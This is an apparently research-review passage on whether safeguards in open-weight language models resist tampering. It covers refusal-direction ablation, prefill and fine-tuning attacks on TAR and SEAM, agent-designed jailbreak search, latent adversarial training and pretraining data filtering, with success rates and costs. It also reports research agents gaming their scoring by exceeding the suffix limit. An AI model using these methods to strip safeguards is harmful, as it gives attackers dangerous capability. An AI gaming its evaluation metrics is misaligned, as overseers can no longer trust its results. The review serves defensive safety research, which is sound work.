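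A good safety claim is like the rating on a burglary-resistant safe. A TL-15 rating means the safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks. A comparable claim for a model would state which attacks the testers tried, how many times they ran each one and how much computing power they used.

### Attacks that need no training

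TAR, RepNoise and SEAM were all built to resist fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2026), the researchers trained their own versions of Llama 3.1 8B with TAR and SEAM, then attacked them without any fine-tuning. They used refusal-direction ablation and a simple prefill. These are the attack success rates on three sets of harmful requests:

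| Requests | Safeguard | No attack | Prefilling | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Ordinary refusal training | 7% | 11% | 97% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% |
| AdvBench | Ordinary refusal training | 5% | 10% | 97% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% |
| BeaverTails | Ordinary refusal training | 13% | 20% | 85% |
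| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |

SEAM offered almost no protection against ablation on HarmBench and AdvBench. This fits how SEAM works, since an attacker who projects a direction out of the weights never takes the training steps that would damage the model. Ablation lowered the SEAM model's MMLU score only from 63.0% to 61.5%.

The prefilling results probably understate how effective that attack could be, because the researchers used one generic opening and did not try to improve it. When Struppek and colleagues tested other models, a general expression of agreement worked much less often than the best prefill.

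In the ablation tests, the researchers tried 96 versions of the edit on the 8B model and counted a request as a success if any version worked. Against SEAM, a single random version succeeded on 5% of HarmBench requests, and 20 random versions together succeeded on 56%. Much of the increase from 1% to 93% therefore came from the number of attempts. Someone with the weights can make that many attempts, though, and would choose the more promising edits instead of picking at random.

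It is less clear how well TAR resisted ablation, because the latest version of the paper gives two sets of figures. In the main comparison, ablation succeeded on 62% of AdvBench requests and 33% of HarmBench requests. A later comparison of attack budgets, which also describes a search over all 96 edits, gives 68% and 77%. In that comparison, just five random edits succeeded on 52% of HarmBench requests, so the 33% can't come from the same test. The paper does not explain the difference.

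The result for TAR on BeaverTails also varies, from 26% in the main comparison to 83% in another experiment that used a different grader and a separate set of BeaverTails requests. All these figures show that ablation can get past TAR, but they don't support a precise estimate of how often.

TAR did better than SEAM in the main comparison. Kuo and colleagues suggest that TAR's simulated attacks suppress harmful behaviour more strongly, and they found that the TAR model's activations separated harmful requests from harmless ones more clearly. But the TAR model scored only 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary model. A less capable model may give fewer answers that a grader counts as harmful, so some of TAR's apparent resistance could be due to lost ability.

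#### Adding ablation to the training

As a remedy, the researchers propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which applies TAR's basic idea to ablation. During training, the software finds a refusal direction at each layer and ablates the one whose removal makes harmful answers most likely. It then adjusts the weights to make those answers less likely in the edited model.

On Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, ART lowered the success rate of ablation from 93% to 49%. With SEAM the rate fell from 80% to 64%, and with TAR from 76% to 55%. Adding a prefill to the ablation raised the rates for the ART models to 56–68%. *Fool's Gold* (2026), which proposes a different defence, counts these remaining successes among the important limits of current methods. ART also made the ordinary Gemma model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

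Training a model to resist one attack may not protect it against another. On Llama 3.1 8B, ART cut the success rate of ablation from 99% to 65%, but the success rate of fine-tuning stayed at about 77%. Combining TAR with ART brought fine-tuning down to 43% and ablation to 67%. Developers can therefore make both attacks less successful by training against both, but each attack still often succeeded against the defence designed to stop it.

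Casper and colleagues point out that each existing adversarial method for tamper resistance trains against a narrow class of attacks. They suggest that training against a more varied set might produce resistance that carries over to other attacks. The ART result is weak evidence for this at best, because training against ablation alone did nothing to stop fine-tuning.

#### Known attacks, missing tests

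None of this required a new attack. Simple prefills were already public, and the full ablation paper came out two months before the TAR paper and almost a year before the SEAM paper. Both TAR and SEAM could have tested the two attacks before publication, though TAR had much less time to try ablation.

Developers might reply that they never claimed their defenses would resist such attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues say their threat model covers supervised fine-tuning and leaves out attacks through prompts. But they also define a tampering attack as any attack that modifies a model's weights, which would include ablation written into the weights. A reader who saw only the term "tamper-resistant" could easily expect more protection than the tests supported.

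*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) found the same gap in other models. It tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that had safety training from the pretraining stage onwards, and a Llama 3.2 1B with a self-destructive safeguard. One attack combined a malicious system prompt with a prefill, and the other ablated refusals. Harmful responses rose substantially under these attacks. Both require fewer resources than retraining. The study recommends that developers test attacks on prompts, internal representations and weights before releasing a model.

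*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no evidence in public disclosures that developers of open-weight models comprehensively evaluate the risks that remain after someone removes the safeguards.

### Giving each attack a fair chance

A weak version of an attack can make almost any defence look good. *TamperBench* addresses this by searching for each attack's best settings on each model. It tested 21 open-weight models, most with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, against nine kinds of tampering. Two of the nine were ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, which can weaken refusals by accident.

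The search keeps the settings that make the model most harmful without lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than 10%. This limit matters because an attacker usually wants a model that still works. Without the limit, one attack cut a model's score from 59% to 18%.

The attacks made every model highly harmful while leaving most of its ability intact. On the StrongREJECT scale from 0 to 1, the most harmful attack on each undefended model with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Jailbreak-tuning was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models. In smaller trials, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B were about as easy to tamper with as the 8B models.

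The researchers also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's usefulness. TAR lowered the average score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. The version that TAR's developers published did somewhat better, reducing the worst score by 0.12, but it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model.

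This benchmark's nine attacks do not include refusal-direction ablation, so a defence could do well against all nine and still fail against ablation, as SEAM did. The benchmark also leaves out defences that try to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model.

### Is it enough to raise the cost?

Developers of these defences can reply that a safeguard doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful. Delaying attackers has some value, and an attacker who has to run many training attempts may give up. Qi and colleagues accept that TAR and RepNoise may make attacks harder in some cases, and that protection against accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning would also be progress.

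Defences have weakened some attacks in tests. In the tests by Kuo and colleagues, TAR lowered the success rate of one fine-tuning attack on Llama 3.1 8B from 77% to 50%. TamperBench also tried a weakened attack with less training and very few harmful examples. After a defence called Booster was tuned against it, the attack's score on Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07.

A defence raises an attacker's cost only if it affects the cheapest attack that works. If a defence raised the price of fine-tuning a large model from $2.50 to $2,500, but ablation still worked and cost $5, the attacker would pay $5. One person can also pay the higher price and share the modified model, so that others don't have to pay it.

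Booster succeeded against the weakened attack, but full-strength fine-tuning still scored at least 0.82 against every version of the defences that the researchers tuned. In 2024, Volkov fine-tuned the refusals out of a Llama 3 model of similar size for less than 50 cents. If the full-strength attack costs close to that, forcing an attacker to use it adds very little to the attacker's costs.

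## Can the next attacks be predicted or discovered before release?

Before releasing a model, a developer can test it only against attacks that already exist. The developer can still use the results to estimate how well the model would resist later attacks, or have AI agents try to invent some of those attacks early. So far, both approaches work better for new variants of known attacks than for new classes of attack.

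### Estimating one attack from others

Che and colleagues tested how well the results of some attacks predict the results of others. They trained Llama 3 8B with eight unlearning methods, which are meant to remove knowledge a model already has, in this case biology that could help someone make a weapon. They saved eight versions of the model during training with each method and added a published TAR model, for a total of 65.

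They ran 11 attacks on every model. Five changed only the prompt, including suffix search, the older AutoPrompt method and a prompt written by hand. The other six were tampering attacks, which disturbed the activations, pruned the weights or fine-tuned the model. They measured each attack by how many percentage points it added to the model's score on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The unlearning methods did not involve training against the prompt attacks, so the prompt attacks could stand in for attacks that a developer had never seen.

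If every attack exploited a separate weakness, the results of ten attacks would be little help in predicting the eleventh. To measure the overlap, the researchers used principal component analysis, which looks for a few combinations of attacks that reproduce most of the differences between models. Suppose one attack adds 5, 10 and 15 points to three models' scores, and another adds 10, 20 and 30. The second result is always twice the first, so one component explains all the variation. A tester who had run the first attack could have skipped the second. In the real data, three components explained 89% of the variation across all 11 attacks.

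The 89% figure is less impressive than it sounds. The analysis did not put the attacks on a common scale, so the ones with the largest effects counted most, and fine-tuning raised scores far more than prompts did. Three components could therefore reach 89% while describing the prompt attacks poorly. The researchers also fitted the components to all 11 attacks at once, so the figure doesn't measure how well they would describe a new attack, which might exploit a weakness that none of the 11 did.

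### Fine-tuning as a ceiling for prompts

A simpler comparison is more useful to a tester. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, then supplied a prompt attack it had kept secret from the researchers who built the defences. The better fine-tuning attack matched or beat this secret attack on 60 models.

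A plausible reason for this is that if the knowledge is still in the weights, a little training can bring most of it out, while a prompt can't change the weights. One unlearning method, representation rerouting, cut the model's score from 70% to 26%, about the same as guessing. The best prompt attack raised it only to 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. A developer who had tried only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

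Fine-tuning undid the unlearning quickly. Che and colleagues report that 16 training steps were enough to recover more than 30 percentage points from every method that had left the model useful, although their list of runs also includes some of 25 and 50 steps. For six of the eight methods, a single step on harmless biology papers restored more than 25 points. The TAR models were more resistant, but they often had difficulty producing fluent text.

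The 65 models are weaker evidence than 65 independent tests would be, because they all descend from one base model, and eight versions saved during the same training run are not independent of one another. For judging whether the pattern would hold for a new unlearning method, the effective sample size is closer to eight than to 65.

The results of the prompt attacks were also closely correlated, at between 0.78 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The researchers predicted the success of the strongest prompt attack on each model from the results of a few other attacks. Adding tampering attacks to the predictors improved the fit from 0.77 to 0.83, where 1 is a perfect fit. But the two strongest prompt attacks, suffix search and AutoPrompt, correlated at 0.88, so leaving one out still left a very similar attack to predict from. The researchers point out that an unforeseen attack may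 have no such close match. They think the experiment therefore understates the value of tampering tests, but it probably also overstates how well anyone could predict an unfamiliar attack.

The predictions were weaker on a different biology test from the UK institute, where most tampering results added little to what could be predicted from a model's ordinary score.

Che and colleagues also repeated the experiment with nine versions of Llama 3 8B, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on all but one model, but it generally did not beat Cascade, a commercial attack that works over several messages. Most older chat models depend on refusals rather than unlearning, so this small experiment may be more relevant to them than the first. It suggests that tests using fine-tuning can underestimate what persistent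 attackers can do through conversation alone.

### Predicting new tampering attacks

An upper limit on how well prompt attacks can work is mainly useful for products that still run an old model. To estimate the risk from someone who has the weights, a developer would need to predict new tampering attacks from old ones, and there is less evidence that such predictions work.

In the unlearning experiments, the results of tampering attacks correlated with one another more weakly and less consistently than those of prompt attacks. Even LoRA and full fine-tuning, which differ mainly in how many parameters they train, gave less similar results than prompt attacks and activation attacks did. Predicting how well one tampering attack will work from the results of another could therefore fail badly. For example, SEAM was built to resist fine-tuning but did little to stop ablation.

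Developers can easily predict that new kinds of malicious fine-tuning will work on models without special defences. In *TamperBench*, six kinds produced average harmfulness scores between 0.76 and 0.84 out of 1, so a developer could safely assume that a seventh would work too. More detailed patterns differed between model families. Among Qwen3 models, the versions with post-training, which includes any safety training, usually ended up less harmful after tampering than the versions without it. Among Llama 3 models, the post-trained versions usually ended up more harmful, partly because they gave better answers once their refusals were gone.

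### Stronger attackers, same model

An attack can also become more effective without any change to its method if a more capable AI model carries it out. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured this with more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. They fine-tuned 22 open-weight models to remove their refusals and had them attack up to 29 targets, using four published methods in which an AI model writes persuasive prompts. An attack counted as a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked.

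The researchers measured general ability by MMLU-Pro scores. Averaged over all targets, an attacker's success rate rose almost in a straight line with its score. For an individual target, the rate depended on the gap between the two models' scores. If a is the attacker's score and t is the target's, both written as fractions, then

logit(success rate) = k·[logit(a) − logit(t)] + b

where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the range from 0 to 1 into an unlimited scale. The typical values were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. For a target that scores 40%, the formula gives these success rates:

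| Attacker's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 40% | 31% |
| 60% | 65% |
| 80% | 91% |

The last row is an extrapolation, since the strongest attacker in the study scored about 62%. But the trend is bad for old open-weight models because the target's score stays at 40% for as long as people use that copy, while attackers can switch to better models every few months.

The formula has had some success with new targets. A curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 family closely matched the results on newer closed models from Google and OpenAI, which the researchers had left out of the fit. It failed for the three sizes of Llama 2 and for Llama 3 8B, which resisted attacks much better than their scores suggested. Panfilov and colleagues think unusually heavy safety training explains this, and note that Llama 2 also tended to refuse harmless requests. They excluded these four models when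 calculating the typical values.

Heavy safety training can delay the effect of better attackers, at least for attacks that resemble human persuasion. It did not protect Llama 2 from suffix search or fine-tuning, which don't depend on persuading the model.

The other half of the pattern, that more capable targets are harder to attack, also has exceptions. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), two kinds of attack succeeded 2.7% of the time on Fable 5, 5.8% on Opus 4.8 and 8.2% on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 adapted to the model's replies or used persuasion.

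The formula estimates how much more effective existing methods will become in the hands of better attackers. A better method shifts the whole curve, as the researchers saw when they compared the four methods. The study also compares different models at about the same time, so it doesn't show what happened to any one target over the years. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting existing systems whenever a much stronger open model comes out. Retesting frozen weights can only show how much protection is left.

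### A test by date and by class

Researchers could test prediction more convincingly by fitting a predictor only to attacks published before a chosen date. They would record its predicted success rate for each later attack on each model, then run those attacks with the same requests, number of attempts and grader. The predictor should also beat a simple guess, such as the average success rate of the earlier attacks.

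They would then repeat the test with whole attack classes removed, because otherwise the predictor could score well by recognising small changes to familiar attacks. For example, it might be given results from prompts and fine-tuning but none from attacks that edit activations, and would then have to estimate how well refusal-direction ablation works.

Research on computer networks shows that testing a detector only on later attacks can overstate how well it will catch new types of attack. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) trained detectors on the earliest 70% of the examples of each attack type and tested them on the latest 30%. One detector caught 99.5% of the later attacks, but when whole types were left out of its training, it caught an average of 69.6% of the attacks of those types. For another detector, a small neural network, the rate fell from 96.2% to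 18.2%.

Leaving a family of attacks out of a detector's training doesn't guarantee a hard test. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) trained a detector for prompts that try to extract a product's hidden instructions. The detector caught 99.98% of attacks from held-out families. All the families had the same goal, so the held-out attacks may have had a lot in common with the ones used in training. Whether a held-out attack is new depends on how the researchers divide attacks into families.

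The order of work also matters, because researchers who have seen the later attacks can easily build that knowledge into the predictor. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), a study of software flaws, guarded well against this. Its rules for finding flaws came from 229 security notices published before April 2026. The researchers finalized the rules before collecting 217 later notices, and ran the test once.

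*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested how well detectors, which are filters that flag harmful prompts before they reach a language model, hold up over time. A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The attacks were prompts written by people in 2023, and the miss rate rose even though the study assumed that nobody tailored a prompt to get past the detector.

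In another comparison, retraining the detector every week, with its own predictions as labels, cut misses from 4% to 0.3%. This worked because the prompts changed gradually. Piet and colleagues expected weekly retraining to miss completely novel attacks, so they built a separate system to look for them.

A dated test of the models themselves would need many attacks run under the same conditions. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) provide much of this data in *Jailbreak Foundry*. They ran 30 prompt attacks, published between October 2023 and December 2025, on ten models with one set of requests and one grader.

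Their results for gpt-oss-120b show why an average would be a poor forecast. The attacks succeeded 9% of the time on average, and half of them never succeeded. But one published in October 2025, two months after the model's release, succeeded 51% of the time by presenting the request as work on a crime report. Another attack from the same month always failed on gpt-oss-120b but succeeded every time on Qwen3-14B.

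Testing the model against a broad set of known attacks before release would have shown OpenAI that it had at least one severe weakness despite a low average attack success rate. An attack published in February 2025, which hides the request in a multi-step puzzle, succeeded 82% of the time. Such testing would not have shown what the next weakness would be.

A good predictor might need to learn a separate rule for each kind of attack. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) collected 10,800 attack attempts using 35 methods, and trained small classifiers to predict from a model's activations which attempts would succeed. Their experiments on a Gemma model indicate that different methods exploit different features of the prompt. If so, a predictor trained on many old attacks could still do poorly on a new kind.

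*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) predicts how vulnerable a model is to known attacks by comparing its behaviour with that of models already tested. This could save a developer time when assessing a new model, but it doesn't predict new attacks on an existing one.

Even a perfectly designed study of such predictions would have too little data. Researchers publish new prompt attacks every month, but only a few new classes of attack have appeared since 2023, so correctly predicting three of them could just be luck.

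### Using agents to invent attacks

A developer could also try to find the attacks itself. *Claudini* (2026) gave AI coding agents a library of 33 methods for suffix search, the results of each method and a program for scoring new ones. An agent proposed a change to the search algorithm, wrote the code, tested it, studied the result and tried again, usually for about a hundred rounds. The agents worked on the search software and did not write the suffixes themselves.

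The first target was gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that labels messages as safe or unsafe. An attack succeeded if the model labelled a harmful request as safe. The best earlier method succeeded on 48% of 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the best method designed by Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 80%. A second, independent run reached 75% with a quite different algorithm.

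The agents had developed these methods on a single request that was not among the 40. The earlier methods did even better on that request but worse on the 40, so they seem to have fitted its details too closely.

In another experiment, the agents worked on the more abstract problem of making small models produce ten random tokens. The researchers then tried the resulting algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained to ignore instructions planted in documents. The best ones succeeded in all 50 tests, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after automatic tuning. Nobody had adapted the algorithms to this model, though they still needed its weights to search for each suffix.

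This is strong evidence that developers should not assume the published version of an attack is as strong as the attack can get. It also shows that training against known attacks can leave a model vulnerable, because suffix search defeated Meta-SecAlign despite such training.

Most of the improvement came from combining parts of earlier methods and adjusting their settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to restart a stuck search. Without the library, when the agents had only the original 2023 suffix search and internet access, the results were much worse. Opus 4.6's best training score (lower is better) was 2.12 without the library and 0.12 with it. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the scores were 6.03 and 1.06. Even without the library, Opus found another published method online and used it.

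The agents also cheated. After one ran out of real improvements, it lengthened the suffix beyond the limit and started each search from its previous best answer. These tricks lowered its training score, where lower is better, but did not help on the held-out requests. A developer using such agents would need to test on held-out requests to avoid mistaking these tricks for a stronger attack.

*Claudini* calls its results a lower bound on what research agents can do, partly because the agents had to run a complete attack to test each idea, whereas a person would test smaller pieces and look at why they failed. That argument is reasonable for new variants, but it doesn't show that better agents would find new classes of attack. These agents could edit only a program that chooses suffixes, so they could not have discovered ablation.

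The suffix search of July 2023 would be a fairer historical case. It combined parts of existing methods, something today's agents do well, so an agent given only the methods known that spring might have found it. This would be hard to test now because current models' training data includes descriptions of the attack.

### Later agents

Other groups have given agents more freedom. In *AutoRISE* (2026), an agent rewrites an entire program for generating prompt attacks and keeps the changes that score better. In *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), Mao, Qian and colleagues used newer models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to look for weaknesses in coding agents that ran on three open-weight models. Before each attack, the researching agent had to write down why the attack should work and what result would prove that explanation wrong.

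The agents found 117 weaknesses, which the researchers grouped into eight families. In one family, routine edits to a software project each look harmless but together remove a security check. The agents then applied what they had learned to a set of new tasks, with one attempt at each, and succeeded 47.0% of the time on average. The best competing method, *AutoRISE*, succeeded 32.8% of the time.

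Two details make this advantage look smaller. The competing methods used a different AI model, Qwen-3.7-Max, to develop their attacks, so the model may account for part of the difference. Replaying the attacks published with the three sets of tasks succeeded about 37% of the time on average, and on one set the replayed attacks did slightly better than the newly discovered ones.

Success during the search was also a poor guide to success on new tasks. When Mao and colleagues removed the component that reviewed the agents' explanations, the success rate fell by less than 2 percentage points during the search but by almost 18 on new tasks. A developer that wants to anticipate later attacks should therefore care more about why an attack worked than about how many succeeded.

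Understanding the causes also made the weaknesses easier to fix. Patches aimed at those causes lowered the attacks' success rate on one set of tasks by 41 percentage points. This work all involved prompts and planted text, so it doesn't show that agents can discover new tampering attacks.

### Early access and better tools

The developer can search for new attacks before anyone else, while it can still change the weights that everyone will download. It also has the training data and earlier versions of the model, which could help it find the cause of a weakness. If its agents discover an attack before release, it can retrain the model and test it again.

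Automation also makes it easier to run known attacks. Fang and colleagues built a system of AI agents that turns a research paper into a working prompt attack in 28 minutes on average. Across 30 reproduced attacks, success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 points in either direction. With tools like this, a developer could test most published prompt attacks within days and would have less excuse for missing one. The system does not yet cover attacks that need access to the weights.

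Attackers can use the same tools after release, and they have more time. Each new paper adds to the library of methods that their agents can combine, and *Claudini* found that the library made a large difference even when the agent stayed the same. Attackers also don't need a hosted agent, since Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, designed suffix algorithms about as good as those from Opus 4.6.

The developer also has to find nearly every weakness, because an attacker needs only one. Suppose a good search could find 20 weaknesses in a model, and the developer fixes 16 of them. If later attackers have an even chance of finding each of the other four, the chance that they find at least one is 1 − (1/2)^4, or 94%. Fixing 18 would lower it to 75%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a search can find most of a model's weaknesses and still do little to protect it.

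If different agents tend to find the same weaknesses, a developer who searches before release would fix the ones that attackers are most likely to find. The evidence is mixed. In *Claudini*, Opus and Kimi independently found the same main idea for forcing random tokens, but two runs with Opus produced very different algorithms against gpt-oss-safeguard. Mao and colleagues found a core of weaknesses shared by both coding agents, and other weaknesses that appeared only in particular settings. The developer of an open-weight model can't test every setting, because other people will use the model in products the developer has never seen.

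A developer could at least let its agents search as widely as an attacker's might, by giving them the weights and activations as well as the prompt and asking them to restore a removed ability by any method. That would allow them to find a new class of attack, which the agents in *Claudini* could not do. But attackers could run the same search a year later with better agents, and keep repeating it for as long as anyone has a copy of the model.

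## Which protections could hold against an attack not yet invented?

Every protection depends on an assumption about the attacker, such as which parts of the model they will change, how much they can spend on training or what information they lack. A new attack succeeds by making that assumption false. Assumptions about the attacker's method go out of date whenever someone invents another method, while assumptions about money or information may last longer.

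| Protection | It works only if the attacker |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | has no way to make the model start complying |
| Tamper-resistant training, such as TAR or SEAM | uses attacks of the kind its designers had in mind |
| Latent adversarial training | can't change the weights or activations |
| Data filtering | can't get the missing material, or can't train the model on it |
| A mathematical guarantee | stays within the limit stated in the proof |

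### Training against disturbed activations

Adversarial training searches for inputs that make a model misbehave, then trains the model to handle them properly. It often leaves failures that the search did not find. Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches among the model's activations instead. The software runs an input through the first few layers, adds the small disturbance that does the most damage to the final answer, and trains the model to give the right answer anyway. If f stands for the layers before the disturbance and g for the layers after it, training minimises the sum, over all examples, of

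max L(g(f(x) + δ), y), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is an input, y is the right answer, L is the loss and δ is the disturbance, whose size can't exceed ε.

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model's inner layers represent an input in compressed, abstract terms. Disturbing those layers may therefore be an easier way to reach a harmful internal state than searching through all possible inputs. If several unknown prompts would lead to the same harmful state, training against that state could protect against all of them.

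The best results came from an image classifier tested against 18 held-out attacks. LAT improved the trade-off between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy under attack by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. Ordinary adversarial training often made the classifier more vulnerable to these attacks than it had been before.

The results for text were weaker. On a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, LAT's advantage against held-out attacks was only about 1%. The researchers also planted hidden triggers in Llama 2 7B, each making the model produce a fixed string of nonsense, and tried to remove them without using the triggers in training. LAT removed them better on one dataset and worse on another, and some settings made the triggers harder to remove. The researchers did not test any jailbreak prompts, so this is weak evidence that LAT would stop a new prompt attack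 on a chat model.

Casper and colleagues also say they were not defending against attackers who can reach the activations. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a targeted version of LAT that searches for disturbances leading to a particular harmful behaviour. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues combined LAT with circuit breaking (also called representation rerouting), which scrambles activations. The combination resisted some prompt attacks better than circuit breaking alone, but further training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid it. LAT may therefore be more useful for protecting products that run an old model than for stopping someone who holds the weights.

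### Leaving the knowledge out

Kuo and colleagues tested attacks that need no training and warned that safeguards will remain vulnerable to simple attacks if they suppress harmful answers but leave the knowledge in the model. Data filtering removes hazardous material before pretraining, so the model never learns it. An attacker then has to supply the missing knowledge, whichever method they use.

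O'Brien and colleagues tried this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They first had a language model list technical terms from thousands of relevant papers. Their filter kept the roughly 92% of pretraining documents that contained fewer than two of these terms. In one version, a small classifier then checked the remaining documents, and only those it classified as hazardous were removed. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed all the remaining documents. Running the two-stage filter on all the data added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

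The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They tested the models' hazardous knowledge with ordinary multiple-choice questions, and again by scoring each possible answer separately so that the model could not compare the options. Guessing would score about 25% on either test.

| Filter | Hazardous knowledge, multiple choice | Hazardous knowledge, options scored separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
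|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| All flagged documents removed | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Classifier used in the last phase of training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The filters removed most of the measurable hazardous knowledge with little effect on general ability. But the unfiltered model was weak, so there was little to remove. A larger model might learn more from whatever the filters missed.

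The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on hazardous biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, while earlier defences added after pretraining had failed within several hundred steps. In the unlearning experiments by Che and colleagues, training on harmless biology papers restored much of what the models had supposedly lost. Training the filtered models on harmless text did not bring the hazardous knowledge back, which suggests that they really lacked it.

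### Ways around a filter

The simplest way around a filter is to put the missing information in the prompt. This worked when O'Brien and colleagues asked the filtered models 1,000 questions and supplied the abstract of the biology paper behind each one. Adding circuit breaking stopped this attack, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with it. The researchers point out that someone who can find the right document could also read it without a model. A model could still save them much of the work of understanding and combining many documents.

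Filtering also changes what a model knows more than how it behaves. Models trained without toxic text are not reliably harder to attack, and some are easier. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that technical facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive or to try to comply with a harmful request. A developer who filters out weapons research would therefore still need refusal training for threats and harassment.

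Some skills also follow from general ability, and a more capable model might work out hazardous facts from harmless ones. In their 2026 review of open-weight risks, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data works better for whole fields of science than for niche topics, and that it may be hard to apply to hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. They also report that OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective, though developers publish too little about their filters to show why.

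Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, measured how much ability carries over in this way. They trained models on protein sequences, with and without proteins from viruses, and tested how well each could predict the effects of mutations. The unfiltered version's score on viral proteins (a correlation, where 1 is perfect) rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest. The filtered version's score rose by 0.071, 36% as much, even though it was trained without viral proteins. Filtering prevented most of the improvement, but general training still produced a good part of it.

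Finally, an attacker can train the model on the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run several thousand. They think good data would be harder to get, and note that the research datasets and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make. Attackers would still need the data even if someone invented a better training method, but anyone who obtained it could share it.

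### Later tests of filtering

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The token-filtered model also scored close to chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in unrelated subjects.

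The 7,000-fold figure doesn't mean retraining the model would be 7,000 times harder. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the largest models on medical papers, the token-filtered model needed about 13 times as much text as an unlearned model to match the unfiltered one, and the document-filtered model needed about 1.5 times as much.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added another step. They filtered medical documents out of pretraining, then used some of the removed documents to train the model in reverse. Every 50 steps, they changed the weights θ to

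θ + cη∇ℓ(θ)

where ℓ is the model's error on medical text, ∇ℓ is its gradient, η is the normal step size and c sets the strength. Ordinary training subtracts the gradient, so adding it makes the model worse at medicine. They then measured how many tokens of medical papers an attacker would need to match the unfiltered model:

| Model parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering and reverse training |
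|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million |

For the largest model, reverse training made the attack about 20 times longer than it was with filtering alone. But the attack was still short, at 2.09 million tokens, or about 0.01% of the text used in pretraining.

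Document filtering lasted only 0.10 million tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's study, compared with 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies used different subjects and model sizes, but much of the difference probably comes from how they measured success. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the model could predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model could. A model can pick up the vocabulary and style of such papers long before it learns enough facts to answer exam questions. When Glarou and Jaggi trained their two largest models past that stopping point, the models with reverse training still did worse on medical questions than those with filtering alone.

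Another approach lets the model learn the hazardous material but confines it to a small set of weights, which the developer deletes before release. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model trained this way resisted fine-tuning for as many steps as one trained on strictly filtered data. The developer can also keep the complete version for trusted users.

The protein models provide the clearest estimate of what it costs to undo filtering. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, found that filtering affected bigger models more and took more computing to undo in them, but restoring the largest model's ability to predict viral sequences still cost only $47 to $79. They estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable data.

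Data filtering therefore protects best against attackers who lack the filtered-out data or the skill to use it. It does little against those who have both, because the attack takes little computing power.

### What a proof can cover

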